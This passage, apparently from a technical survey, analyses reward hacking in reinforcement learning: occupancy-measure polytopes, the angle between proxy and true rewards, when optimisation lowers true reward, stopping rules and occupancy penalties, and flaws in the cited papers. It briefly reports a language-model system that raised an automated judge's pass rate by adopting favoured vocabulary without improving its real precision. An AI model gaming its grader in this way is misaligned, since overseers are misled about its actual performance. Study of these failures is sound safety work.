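None of these methods yet provides the agent that Proposition 5 assumes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant will be difficult, and Neth doubts that an agent can do so for attributes the human cannot measure. Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure was practical only in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares, and it required a simulator to compute the baseline. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to such simple settings, mainly because the measures require observable states.

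*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly used tests to study side effects in agents built on language models. One such test, ToolEmu, replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, which lets researchers find risky actions without causing damage. This can reveal that an agent makes changes nobody asked for, but it does not prevent those changes when the agent is in use.

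## How proxy reward and true reward diverge in reinforcement learning

An agent that optimises a fixed proxy often increases the true reward at first and then reduces it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) attribute this reversal to the geometry of what the agent can do. In their model, which has no attributes or shared resource, the agent acts one step at a time, and what it can achieve depends on where its actions lead.

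### States, actions and policies

The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A. A starting distribution μ gives the probability of beginning in each state, and τ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, regardless of what happened earlier. A state here is the agent's situation at one moment, such as its square on a grid, whereas a state in the attribute model lists the level of everything the human cares about.

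A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to every action a in every state s. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J_R(π) is its expected return under the reward function R. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. The human cares about the true reward, R0, while the agent optimises the proxy reward, R1. A policy's true reward means its expected return under R0.

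### Occupancy measures form a polytope

Expected return is usually a complicated function of a policy's action probabilities. It becomes simple if one describes the policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

If γ is 0.9 and an agent stays in one state and repeats one action forever, the entry for that pair is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, and all other entries are zero. Under any policy the entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10. The expected return is then a weighted sum:

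J_R(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a).

Every reward function is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure. Nothing important gets lost in this description, because one can recover the policy in every state that the agent visits. The probability of action a in state s is η(s, a) divided by the sum of all the entries for s. (The formula that Karwowski and colleagues print has an extra factor of 1 − γ, with which the probabilities would not add up to 1.)

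Not every list of numbers is achievable. The entries cannot be negative, and the visits to each state must match the ways of getting there:

Σ_a η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} τ(s, a, s′) η(s, a).

The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side adds the probability of starting in s′ to the discounted flow into it from all states. These conditions are linear and finite in number, and no entry of an occupancy measure can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces. The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, because in each state the last action's probability follows from the others.

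Each corner of the polytope is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, and every other point is a weighted average of corners. For example, if an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of theirs, and some single policy has that same occupancy measure. On a face, at least one entry of the occupancy measure is zero, so the agent never takes some action in some state. Maximising a reward means finding the point furthest in the direction set by that reward, and at least one corner is always optimal.

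### The angle between two rewards

Measuring how wrong a proxy is requires a distance between reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that subtracting one list of rewards from the other works poorly. Multiplying all rewards by 100 produces a large difference but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two lists of tiny rewards with opposite signs differ very little, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

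Other changes to the reward also leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding 1 to every reward adds 1/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. In potential shaping, the designer gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, suitably discounted, when the agent leaves. Over a whole run the bonuses and deductions cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the agent started. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same.

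Karwowski and colleagues remove the irrelevant part of each reward by projecting the reward onto the directions in which occupancy measures can vary. The reward angle, θ, is the angle between the projected true reward and the projected proxy. At 0 degrees the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 180 degrees they rank them in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret for a family of distances between reward functions that includes the angle. Worst-case regret is, roughly, the most true reward one could lose by switching to a policy that scores at least as well on the proxy. If the angle is small, this loss must also be small. If it is large, at least one such switch loses a lot of true reward, but the bounds don't show whether an agent will make that switch during training.

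### Almost every proxy misranks some policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher return than another under the proxy but a lower return under the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy return never lowers its true return.

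Unhackability is a very strong requirement. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy that is unhackable over all policies must either rank them exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return, unless the true reward itself gives every policy the same return.

If a policy takes every action with positive probability, a small change to it can raise proxy reward and lower true reward unless the angle θ between the two projected rewards is zero. When the projected proxy reward R1 and true reward R0 are both scaled to length 1, moving the occupancy measure by a small multiple ε of R1 − R0 raises proxy reward by ε(1 − cos θ) and lowers true reward by the same amount. At 45 degrees, this amount is about 0.29ε. The move is possible because the policy's occupancy measure lies inside the polytope of achievable occupancy measures, not on its boundary.

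The result still holds when we consider only policies whose return is within some margin of the best, however small the margin, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still contain small regions in which the policy can be varied in every direction.

Unhackable proxies do exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

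Even the first proxy can rank policies wrongly once the robot can randomise. A policy of cleaning the attic with probability one half, and nothing else, has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a lower proxy reward, 0, but a higher true reward, 1.

The proof for the finite case gradually rotates the true reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Before the first reversal, some pair must tie. The reward at that point ranks no two policies in the wrong order, but it ties some policies that the true reward distinguishes.

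Later work treats the definition of unhackability as a limiting case. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive and looks for a notion of a reasonable proxy, since low true reward is unsurprising when the proxy is unrelated to the goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains unhackability for a set of only two policies, a reference policy and the policy optimal for the proxy.

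Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to come across. For example, they do not expect a robot to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Whether it does depends on which policies the agent passes through.

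### Where the path bends

Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which always moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest per unit of distance. They expect most training methods to follow roughly this path because steepest ascent resembles gradient-based optimisation.

Inside the polytope, proxy reward increases fastest in the direction of the projected proxy. If both projected rewards have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, true reward changes by cos θ per unit of distance in that direction. True reward therefore rises from the first step if θ is below 90 degrees. An agent that begins by choosing actions uniformly at random starts inside the polytope, so it can always move some distance in this direction before reaching the boundary.

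Eventually the path reaches a face, where the agent has completely stopped taking some action in some state. Because the frequency of that action cannot fall below zero, the agent continues along the face in the direction closest to the proxy. True reward may keep rising in this new direction, or it may fall.

The path can bend again at each further face, but its angle to the proxy can only grow or stay the same. Suppose instead that the next stretch of the path gained proxy reward faster per unit of distance than the current one. Because the polytope is convex, the agent could go in a straight line from the start of the current stretch to the end of the next. This line would also gain proxy reward faster than the current stretch, which contradicts the assumption that the current stretch is the steepest available.

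As optimisation continues, the policy moves at a growing angle to the proxy reward, so further optimisation can lower more of the possible true rewards. Karwowski and colleagues therefore expect a drop in true reward to become more likely.

### An example in the plane

Two states with two actions each give a two-dimensional polytope with four corners. In an example constructed for illustration, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the agent starts at (1, 0.5). The proxy reward points in the direction (0, 1) and the true reward in the direction (0.71, 0.71), so the reward angle between them is 45 degrees.

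The agent first moves straight up to the slanted edge at (1, 1.5), which raises true reward from 1.06 to 1.77. From there it can raise the proxy only by moving left along the edge to the corner (0, 2). Each unit of distance along the edge adds 0.45 to the proxy and subtracts 0.32 from true reward, which ends at 1.41. The best corner for the human is (2, 1), where true reward is 2.12.

The line perpendicular to the slanted edge makes an angle of 27 degrees with the proxy, so true reward can fall along the edge only if the reward angle is larger than 27 degrees and the true reward points to the correct side of the proxy. The next table shows this for different true rewards. The proxy, and therefore the agent's path, is the same in every row.

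| True reward, measured from the proxy | At the start | At the edge | At the end | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° clockwise | 1.06 | 1.77 | 1.41 | Rises, then falls |
| 20° clockwise | 0.81 | 1.75 | 1.88 | Rises throughout |
| 45° anticlockwise | −0.35 | 0.35 | 1.41 | Rises throughout |
| 100° clockwise | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.35 | Falls throughout |
| 100° anticlockwise | −1.07 | −1.25 | −0.35 | Falls, then rises |

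True reward therefore does not always follow the same curve when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about language models, and reports that Khalaf and others found these four courses in systems that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. True performance can also stay flat. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised an automated judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but its precision in identifying defects had not changed.

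Even after a drop, true reward can end above its initial level, as in the first row, leaving the human better off than at the start. But an agent that starts at (1.9, 0.5), closer to the best corner, begins with a true reward of 1.70, briefly reaches 2.09 and ends at 1.41.

Small errors in a proxy may do no harm at all. In this polygon, every proxy within 18 degrees of the true reward has the same best corner, (2, 1), so full optimisation leads to the best policy. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the switch between corners with a process that has two states, two actions and two proxies, R1 and R2. True reward drops when the agent optimises R2, whose best policy lies at a different corner. (Their text puts R1 at the larger angle from the true reward. By their own tables R1 is halfway between the true reward and R2, so R2 must be the more distant proxy, as the theory would suggest.)

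### How often true reward drops

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues ran a large computer experiment with four kinds of environment.

| Environment | How it works | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | The agent moves on a square grid, and the run ends in either of two opposite corners | Sides of 2 to 14 squares |
| Cliff | A grid with a cliff along the bottom row; moves next to it slip with probability 0.5 | Sides of 2 to 9 squares |
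| Random | The transition probabilities are random, and two states end the run | 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions |
| Tree | Each action leads to a branch; half of the end points stop the run and the others lead back to the root | Depths of 2 to 9 |

In each environment, they drew two reward functions, R0 and R1, at random and set a random share of the values to zero. R0 served as the true reward. The proxies were mixtures of the two, (1 − t)R0 + tR1, with ten values of t per run. A small t gives a proxy close to the true reward. Two random vectors with many entries are usually almost perpendicular, so the proxies covered a wide range of angles to the true reward. The discount factor also varied, from 0.5 to 0.99.

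The experiment used two measures of optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the agent pursues the proxy. With maximal causal entropy, the agent receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, and a smaller bonus means more pressure. With Boltzmann rationality, the probability that the agent picks an action grows exponentially with the action's long-run value under the proxy, and more pressure makes the agent more likely to pick the highest-value action. Both agents act at random at zero pressure and follow an optimal policy for the proxy at full pressure.

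Karwowski and colleagues scaled true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The size of the drop, which they call normalised drop height, is the highest true reward at any level of pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. In the polygon above it is one sixth. (In an appendix they subtract the other way round, as does the definition in the preprint by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), which would make every drop negative.)

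Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop. Each pair of rewards appears twice, once for each measure of pressure, so there are only about half as many separate cases. The choice of measure made little difference. The sizes of the drops roughly followed an exponential distribution, with many small drops and few large ones.

The paper's introduction says that drops in true reward occur "with high probability", which overstates a rate of about one in five. The paper's later description of them as common but not universal fits the data better. Geometry may partly explain why they are not more frequent. In a large environment, a randomly drawn true reward usually differs from the proxy in ways that have little to do with the face the path has just reached, so true reward keeps rising, but more slowly.

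In further tests on random environments, Karwowski and colleagues varied one factor at a time and measured its correlation with the size of the drop.

| Factor | Correlation with the size of the drop |
|---|---|
| Reward angle | 0.29 |
| Discount factor | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Sparsity of the rewards | −0.09 |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not statistically significant) |

Drops in true reward are larger at larger angles between the proxy and the true reward, as expected from the geometry, and slightly smaller for short-sighted agents (those with a low discount factor). True reward also tends to peak later when the angle is smaller (a correlation of −0.34). But the angle accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop, which is unsurprising because two true rewards at the same 45 degrees from the proxy followed different courses in the polygon. Karwowski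 and colleagues call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, although the correlation is only −0.06.

The 19.3% rate also depends on the choice of rewards. Mixing the true reward with random numbers conveniently produces proxies at many angles to it, but people don't design proxies that way. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pan and others constructed proxies by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. That sample is very small and the experiment used a different criterion, so it cannot correct the estimate, but it suggests that the rate for proxies people write could be quite different.

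### Does the geometry capture the real problem?

Karwowski and colleagues summarised their argument in a forum post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, and one commenter objected that it misses the central problem. The commenter argued that optimising a proxy gives an approximately optimal result if the proxy is approximately right everywhere. In the standard examples, however, the proxy breaks down completely outside familiar circumstances. When the British paid a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the bounty no longer even roughly reflected what the British wanted.

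An illustrative example of this case in the model has one state and three actions: hunting snakes, doing nothing and farming snakes. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 3. The true and proxy rewards agree perfectly as long as people only hunt or do nothing, but the reward angle is 131 degrees because it depends on all three actions, including farming.

The geometry does cover breakdowns of this kind, as cases where the angle θ is large, but the British could not have estimated θ from what they had seen. The objection therefore applies less to the explanation than to any method that requires the human to know θ.

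Some later work defines proxies by their correlation with true reward in behaviour already observed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a definition in which a proxy has a given correlation with true reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy mixes hunting and doing nothing, the bounty would count as a perfect proxy and farming would count as hacking.

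The snake example also shows that true reward can rise and then fall for reasons other than the faces of the polytope. At 131 degrees, steepest ascent on the proxy from the middle of the polytope lowers true reward immediately. But real people would probably hunt more snakes first and discover farming later, so the number of wild snakes would fall before the scheme went wrong. The delay would come from how people search for better policies.

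Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning with language models resembles steepest ascent in the space of occupancy measures. Karwowski and colleagues cite a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which language models showed the same rise and fall when optimised against a learned reward. The drop was smaller with larger reward models and more training data. The study supports the general pattern in much larger systems, but the similar curve could have a different cause there.

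### Comparison with the attribute model

The attribute model behaves in much the same way in two dimensions. In the running example, true utility x + y points at 45 degrees to the proxy x. From (3, 3), true utility rises while an efficient agent spends the unused resource, then falls once the agent can raise x only by lowering y. In both models, the proxy and the true objective agree until a constraint binds, after which they may diverge.

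A proxy reward in reinforcement learning assigns a number to every action in every state, and any of these numbers may be wrong. Omitting something is the special case in which the proxy gives it no weight. Optimisation always drives omitted attributes to their lower bounds in the attribute model, but in a Markov decision process it can increase behaviour that the proxy ignores, if the agent needs that behaviour to earn proxy reward.

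The loss from a wrong proxy also depends on the shape of the boundary. In the running example, the resource limit is a smooth curve, so a proxy with slightly wrong weights leads to a slightly worse state. A polytope has corners, so slightly wrong weights usually lead to exactly the same policy as the true reward. Once the error is large enough, the best policy for the proxy jumps to another corner, and the loss can appear all at once.

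Losses in this model are always bounded, though they can still be disastrous if the environment's worst policies are disastrous. For example, if all true rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, every policy's return lies between −10 and 10. Karwowski and colleagues consider one finite environment at a time, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's loss theorem covers a family of worlds with ever lower bounds on utility.

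Skalse and colleagues say that the loss theorem covers only environments with diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs, whereas hackability arises in every Markov decision process. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not require those conditions. The hackability result is more general but has a much weaker conclusion, because it means only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, while the loss theorem applies to every path that fully optimises the proxy.

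## When to stop optimising a proxy reward, and what stopping costs

The human cannot observe true reward during training, so they cannot stop when it begins to fall. But they can watch how quickly proxy reward grows as the policy changes, and Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on that rate. If the human knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, the rule ends training before true reward can drop.

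### The stopping theorem

Theorem 1 compares two policies, A and B, with occupancy measures η_A and η_B. Let ‖R1‖ be the length of the projected proxy reward. Some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy ranks A above B if and only if

[J_R1(π_B) − J_R1(π_A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖R1‖.

The left side is the proxy reward the agent gains per unit of distance when it moves from A to B. If this gain reaches the threshold on the right, B is at least as good as A under every true reward the human considers possible. Otherwise, B is worse than A under at least one of them.

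To prove this, let α be the angle between the move and the proxy. The left side equals ‖R1‖ cos α, so the condition is equivalent to cos α < sin θ, or α + θ > 90°. A true reward drops during a move exactly when the angle between the reward and the move exceeds 90°.

1. The angle between the move and a possible true reward is at most α + θ. If α + θ is 90 degrees or less, no possible true reward drops.
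2. If α + θ is more than 90 degrees, rotate the proxy by θ directly away from the move. The result is a possible true reward at an angle of α + θ to the move, so it drops. (If α + θ is more than 180 degrees, the proxy itself drops, and the proxy is also a possible true reward.)

The published theorem is stated for any θ up to 180 degrees, but its proof holds only up to 90. At 180 degrees the true reward could be the exact opposite of the proxy, so no move that raises the proxy would be safe. But sin θ would be zero, so all such moves would satisfy the condition.

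The corollary applies the theorem to each step of training. The human stops at the first policy from which the next step would gain less than sin θ · ‖R1‖ per unit of distance. Every earlier step gained at least that much, so no possible true reward has dropped at any of them.

The inequality in the pseudocode for this rule is reversed in both the preprint and the conference version. As written, the agent continues while the gain is at or below the threshold. An agent that starts inside the polytope gains proxy reward at the highest possible rate, so it would stop before its first step. The inequality is correct in the corollary and in the forum post by Karwowski and colleagues. The pseudocode also uses the proxy's length before projection, which is never less than its length after projection, so the agent might stop too soon even with the inequality corrected.

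### The rule in the plane

In the planar example from the previous section, the agent gains 1 unit of proxy reward per unit of distance as it moves up to the slanted edge, then 0.45 per unit as it moves along the edge to the corner (0, 2).

If θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71 and the agent stops at the edge. If θ is 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34 and the agent continues to the corner. The decision changes at about 27 degrees.

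Two possible true rewards lie at 45 degrees from the proxy. Along the edge, the reward in the direction (0.71, 0.71) falls from 1.77 to 1.41, while the reward in the direction (−0.71, 0.71) rises from 0.35 to 1.41. Stopping avoids a loss of 0.35 in the first case and forgoes a gain of 1.06 in the second. The proxy changes in the same way in both cases, so the human cannot tell them apart by watching it.

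Karwowski and colleagues write that beyond the stopping point exactly one possible true reward would almost surely fall, while most others would rise. Here, more than one falls. About a fifth of the directions within 45 degrees of the proxy, those more than 27 degrees clockwise from it, lose true reward along the edge, and the rest gain.

If the human considers all these directions equally likely, continuing raises expected true reward. The directions are spread evenly around the proxy, so their average points along it, and proxy reward is still rising. This holds at every point of the path, so someone who only wants the highest expected true reward would never stop early. The stopping rule suits a human for whom a fall in true reward is much worse than a missed gain.

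### In what sense the stopping point is optimal

Karwowski and colleagues also claim in the corollary that if the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. They give no separate proof, and the claim, taken literally, is false in the planar example, where the worst-case true reward is 0.35 at the stopping point and 1.41 at the corner.

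The claim works better when applied to gains since the start. Both true rewards have gained 0.71 at the stopping point, but the first has gained only 0.35 at the corner. In two dimensions, when steepest ascent starts inside the polytope, the stopping point always has the largest guaranteed gain of any point on the path.

With three or more dimensions even this can fail, because the path may turn a second time in a new direction. In a constructed example, the proxy has length 1 and points along the third axis, and θ is 45 degrees. The agent moves 1 unit along the third axis, then 2 units in the direction (0.50, 0, 0.87), and then along an edge in the direction (0.35, 0.71, 0.61). The rule stops the agent before this edge, where the proxy reward rises by only 0.61 per unit. The guaranteed gain in true reward since the start is 1.22 at the stopping point, but would be 1.28 half a unit further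 along.

In any number of dimensions, steepest ascent stops at a policy that is optimal in a different sense, because no other policy is certain to be at least as good. Since the polytope is convex, the agent could move in a straight line from the stopping point to any other policy. Proxy reward cannot rise faster along that line than in the steepest available direction, which falls short of the threshold. By Theorem 1, some possible true reward therefore ranks the stopping point above the other policy. The stopping point is also at least as good as every earlier policy on the path under every possible true reward.

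If the gain per unit of distance can recover after falling, the rule may stop too soon. It still prevents a drop, because the theorem applies to each step separately.

### A bound on the missed reward

Proposition 5 is meant to limit how much true reward the human misses compared with the best policy. If both rewards have length 1 after projection, the loss is supposed to be at most

D − d cos θ,

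where D is the greatest distance between any two occupancy measures and d is the distance from the first policy to the last. The reasoning is that the human could gain at most D in total, and that the agent has already gained at least d cos θ.

At the stopping point in the plane, D is 2.83 and d is 1, so the bound is 2.12. The actual loss is 0.35 or 1.06, depending on the true reward.

The second half of the reasoning holds only until the path first bends. Where the path runs at an angle α to the proxy, true reward may grow by as little as cos(α + θ) per unit of distance, which is less than cos θ and may be negative.

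The bound can also fail. Suppose we stretch the polygon so that its corners are (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 1) and (0, 2), and start the agent at (9.9, 0.5). If it optimises the proxy fully, it climbs to the slanted edge and follows it to (0, 2). D is then 10.2 and d is 10.0, so the bound for an angle of 45 degrees is 3.1. But if the true reward is (0.71, 0.71), the agent ends with a reward of 1.41, while the reward at the best corner, (10, 1), is 7.78. The human has missed 6.4, about twice the bound.

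Replacing d cos θ with a sum over the stretches of the path, where each stretch contributes its length times cos(α + θ), repairs the bound. None of these terms is negative before the rule stops, so the length of the first stretch alone gives a valid but weaker bound for an agent that follows the rule.

### How much the rule gives up in practice

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same environments and rewards, where true reward had earlier dropped in 19.3% of cases. They approximated steepest ascent with their two measures of optimisation pressure and based the threshold on the actual angle between the two rewards. They report that true reward did not drop in any case. The theorem guarantees this when θ is correct, so the result mainly confirms that the approximations work. In 320 of the 30,400 cases, numerical instability kept them from calculating the loss.

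The next table shows how much true reward the rule gave up. Each range covers the two measures of pressure.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 43.8–44.5% | 42.3–44.4% |
| Grid with a penalty-free route between the corners | 40.5–41.2% | 36.1–37.2% |
| Grid with random penalties | 28.8–31.0% | 21.1–21.7% |
| Tree | 20.1–21.2% | 9.1–9.6% |
| Random transitions | 10.1–10.4% | 0.1% |

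Stopping early lost an average of 26% of the reward over all cases. In the random environments, half of the cases lost almost nothing, and a minority with large losses accounted for most of the average. Results varied widely in most environments. Some cases lost all or nearly all of the reward, while in one case stopping early increased it by 62%.

Karwowski and colleagues were somewhat surprised by the size of these losses. The losses arise because the rule is strict when θ is large. If θ is 60 degrees, the agent must stop as soon as its path deviates from the proxy direction by more than 30 degrees. In an environment with many states and actions, an agent that starts at random may soon reach a face of the polytope that forces it to turn further than that. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

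Even when full optimisation would have led to a drop, the rule seems to pay off only if the drop is large. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a straight line to these cases, which predicts that stopping early loses 0.388 minus 1.863 times the size of the drop. By this line, which explains only 23% of the variation, stopping early breaks even when the drop is about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. Most drops were smaller than this. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method for situations where avoiding a drop is essential.

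### If the angle is wrong

All of this assumes that θ is an upper limit. If the human sets it too low, the agent may lose as much true reward as it would without a stopping rule. In the plane, suppose the true reward is (0.71, 0.71) but the human believes that the angle is at most 20 degrees. The agent then continues along the edge, and true reward falls from 1.77 to 1.41, just as it would with no stopping rule. An estimate of 26 degrees would have the same result, but 27 degrees would prevent the drop.

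Setting θ too high is safer but may sacrifice more reward. In this example, raising θ above 27 degrees makes no further difference, because every value up to 90 stops the agent at the same edge. On a path with many bends, each increase in θ may stop the agent at an earlier bend.

In the example of the bounty for dead snakes, the angle was 131 degrees, which is outside the range where the theorem holds. A human who knew this would have had no safe first step. Someone who had only seen people hunt snakes might have assumed the angle was near zero and never stopped optimising.

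### The cost of measuring distance

To apply the rule, the human also needs the occupancy measure of every policy along the path. Calculating it exactly means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each action in each state. The largest grid in the experiment has 14 by 14 squares and five actions, which gives 980 unknowns. But if thirty yes-or-no features describe a state, there are about a billion states and at least as many unknowns.

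Alternatively, the human can estimate the occupancy measure from sample runs, though Karwowski and colleagues say this may be expensive and noisy. Noise is especially a problem for small steps, because random errors in the estimates make two similar policies look further apart than they are. The proxy gain per unit of distance then looks too low, and the agent may stop too soon.

Projecting the proxy also takes a lot of computation, because the standard formula requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every state. Karwowski and colleagues designed, but did not implement, a method that needs less computation. It searches for the potential shaping that removes the irrelevant part of the reward. Their experiments took about 100 hours on a 64-core machine and another 100 on an 8-core one, although none of the random environments in the main experiment had more than 512 states.

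They also consider exact steepest ascent infeasible in these environments, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. This may be too pessimistic, since only |S| + |S||A| linear conditions define the polytope, and one can find the steepest direction from these without listing its exponentially many corners. They did run exact steepest ascent on a process with three states and two actions, using five proxies. The agent continued to the end with two of them, and with two others it stopped as soon as its path bent past the critical angle.

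### Optimising for the worst case directly

The stopping rule can only choose among policies that the agent passes through. Proposition 4 instead looks for the policy with the highest worst-case true reward among all policies. If every possible true reward has the same projected length as the proxy, this policy maximises

J_R1(π) − tan θ · ‖R1‖ · ‖η⊥‖,

where η⊥ is the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy. Moving in the direction of the proxy is good under every possible true reward. Moving sideways is good under some and bad under others, so the formula subtracts a penalty, which grows with θ. The objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one.

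As with the corollary, the answer depends on the policy against which rewards are measured. The angle determines how a true reward ranks policies, but not the constant it adds to all of them, so the human has to choose a reference policy to compare the worst cases of different rewards. In the planar example, if the reference is the starting policy, Proposition 4 and the stopping rule both select the edge at an angle of 45 degrees and the corner at 20 degrees. If the reference is the corner (0, 0), Proposition 4 selects (0, 2) at both angles.

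The proposition also requires θ to be less than 90 degrees and takes the same measurement effort as the rule. Karwowski and colleagues tested only the rule.

### Penalising distance from a known policy

The human may already have a policy that works tolerably well, such as a model of how people drive. *Correlated Proxies* starts from such a base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount.

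Let μ be a policy's occupancy measure multiplied by 1 − γ, so that its entries add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. The distance from the base policy is the square root of the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base.

Dividing by μ_base makes it very costly to do often what the base policy does rarely. Let G0 and G1 be the policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Theorem 5.1 then guarantees that

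G0 ≥ (1/r) · [G1 − √(1 − r²) · √χ²],

as long as the policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to a policy at distance √χ² can raise the mean of this difference by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem.

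The correlation r is the cosine of an angle, and √(1 − r²) is its sine. The guarantee is therefore positive exactly when the proxy gain per unit of distance exceeds the sine of that angle. The stopping rule has the same form but measures distances and angles differently. A human who can judge true reward under the base policy can estimate r from that policy's behaviour alone, without knowing the shape of the polytope. However, potential shaping of the proxy can change r, even though it leaves the ranking of policies the same.

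The snake bounty illustrates the theorem. Its true and proxy rewards differ only for farming, which has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 3. Suppose that under the base policy people farm 1% of the time and divide the rest equally between hunting and doing nothing. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.73. The theorem's lower bound on the gain from always hunting is 0.22 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.99. The lower bound for always farming is −3.25, so a human who maximises this bound would choose hunting, even though farming has three times the proxy reward.

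If people never farm under the base policy, the correlation is 1 and the penalty is zero, but the theorem then excludes every policy that involves farming. This partly answers the objection that proxies fail in unfamiliar circumstances, since the method keeps the agent close to familiar ones. It also means the agent misses any good behaviour that the base policy never shows.

A positive guarantee may not be available. For any r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the lower bound is never above zero. The human can stay at the base policy, where the bound is zero.

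### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns from a reward based on people's preferences. Developers already use a related penalty here, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's responses and the original model's. This penalty compares the probabilities of actions, not how often each state occurs.

The two kinds of penalty differ when small changes in behaviour add up over time. *Correlated Proxies* simulates diabetes treatment with a proxy that prioritises saving on insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy has similar action probabilities to it, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a lower bound on true reward. The two kinds of penalty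 are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for a model that holds longer conversations or uses tools.

The type of divergence matters too. If the new policy does something a thousand times as often as the base policy, the KL penalty for each occurrence is about 7 (the natural logarithm of a thousand), while the chi-squared penalty is about a thousand.

The method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and uses its output to estimate the distance, which avoids calculating occupancy measures exactly. The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

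| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

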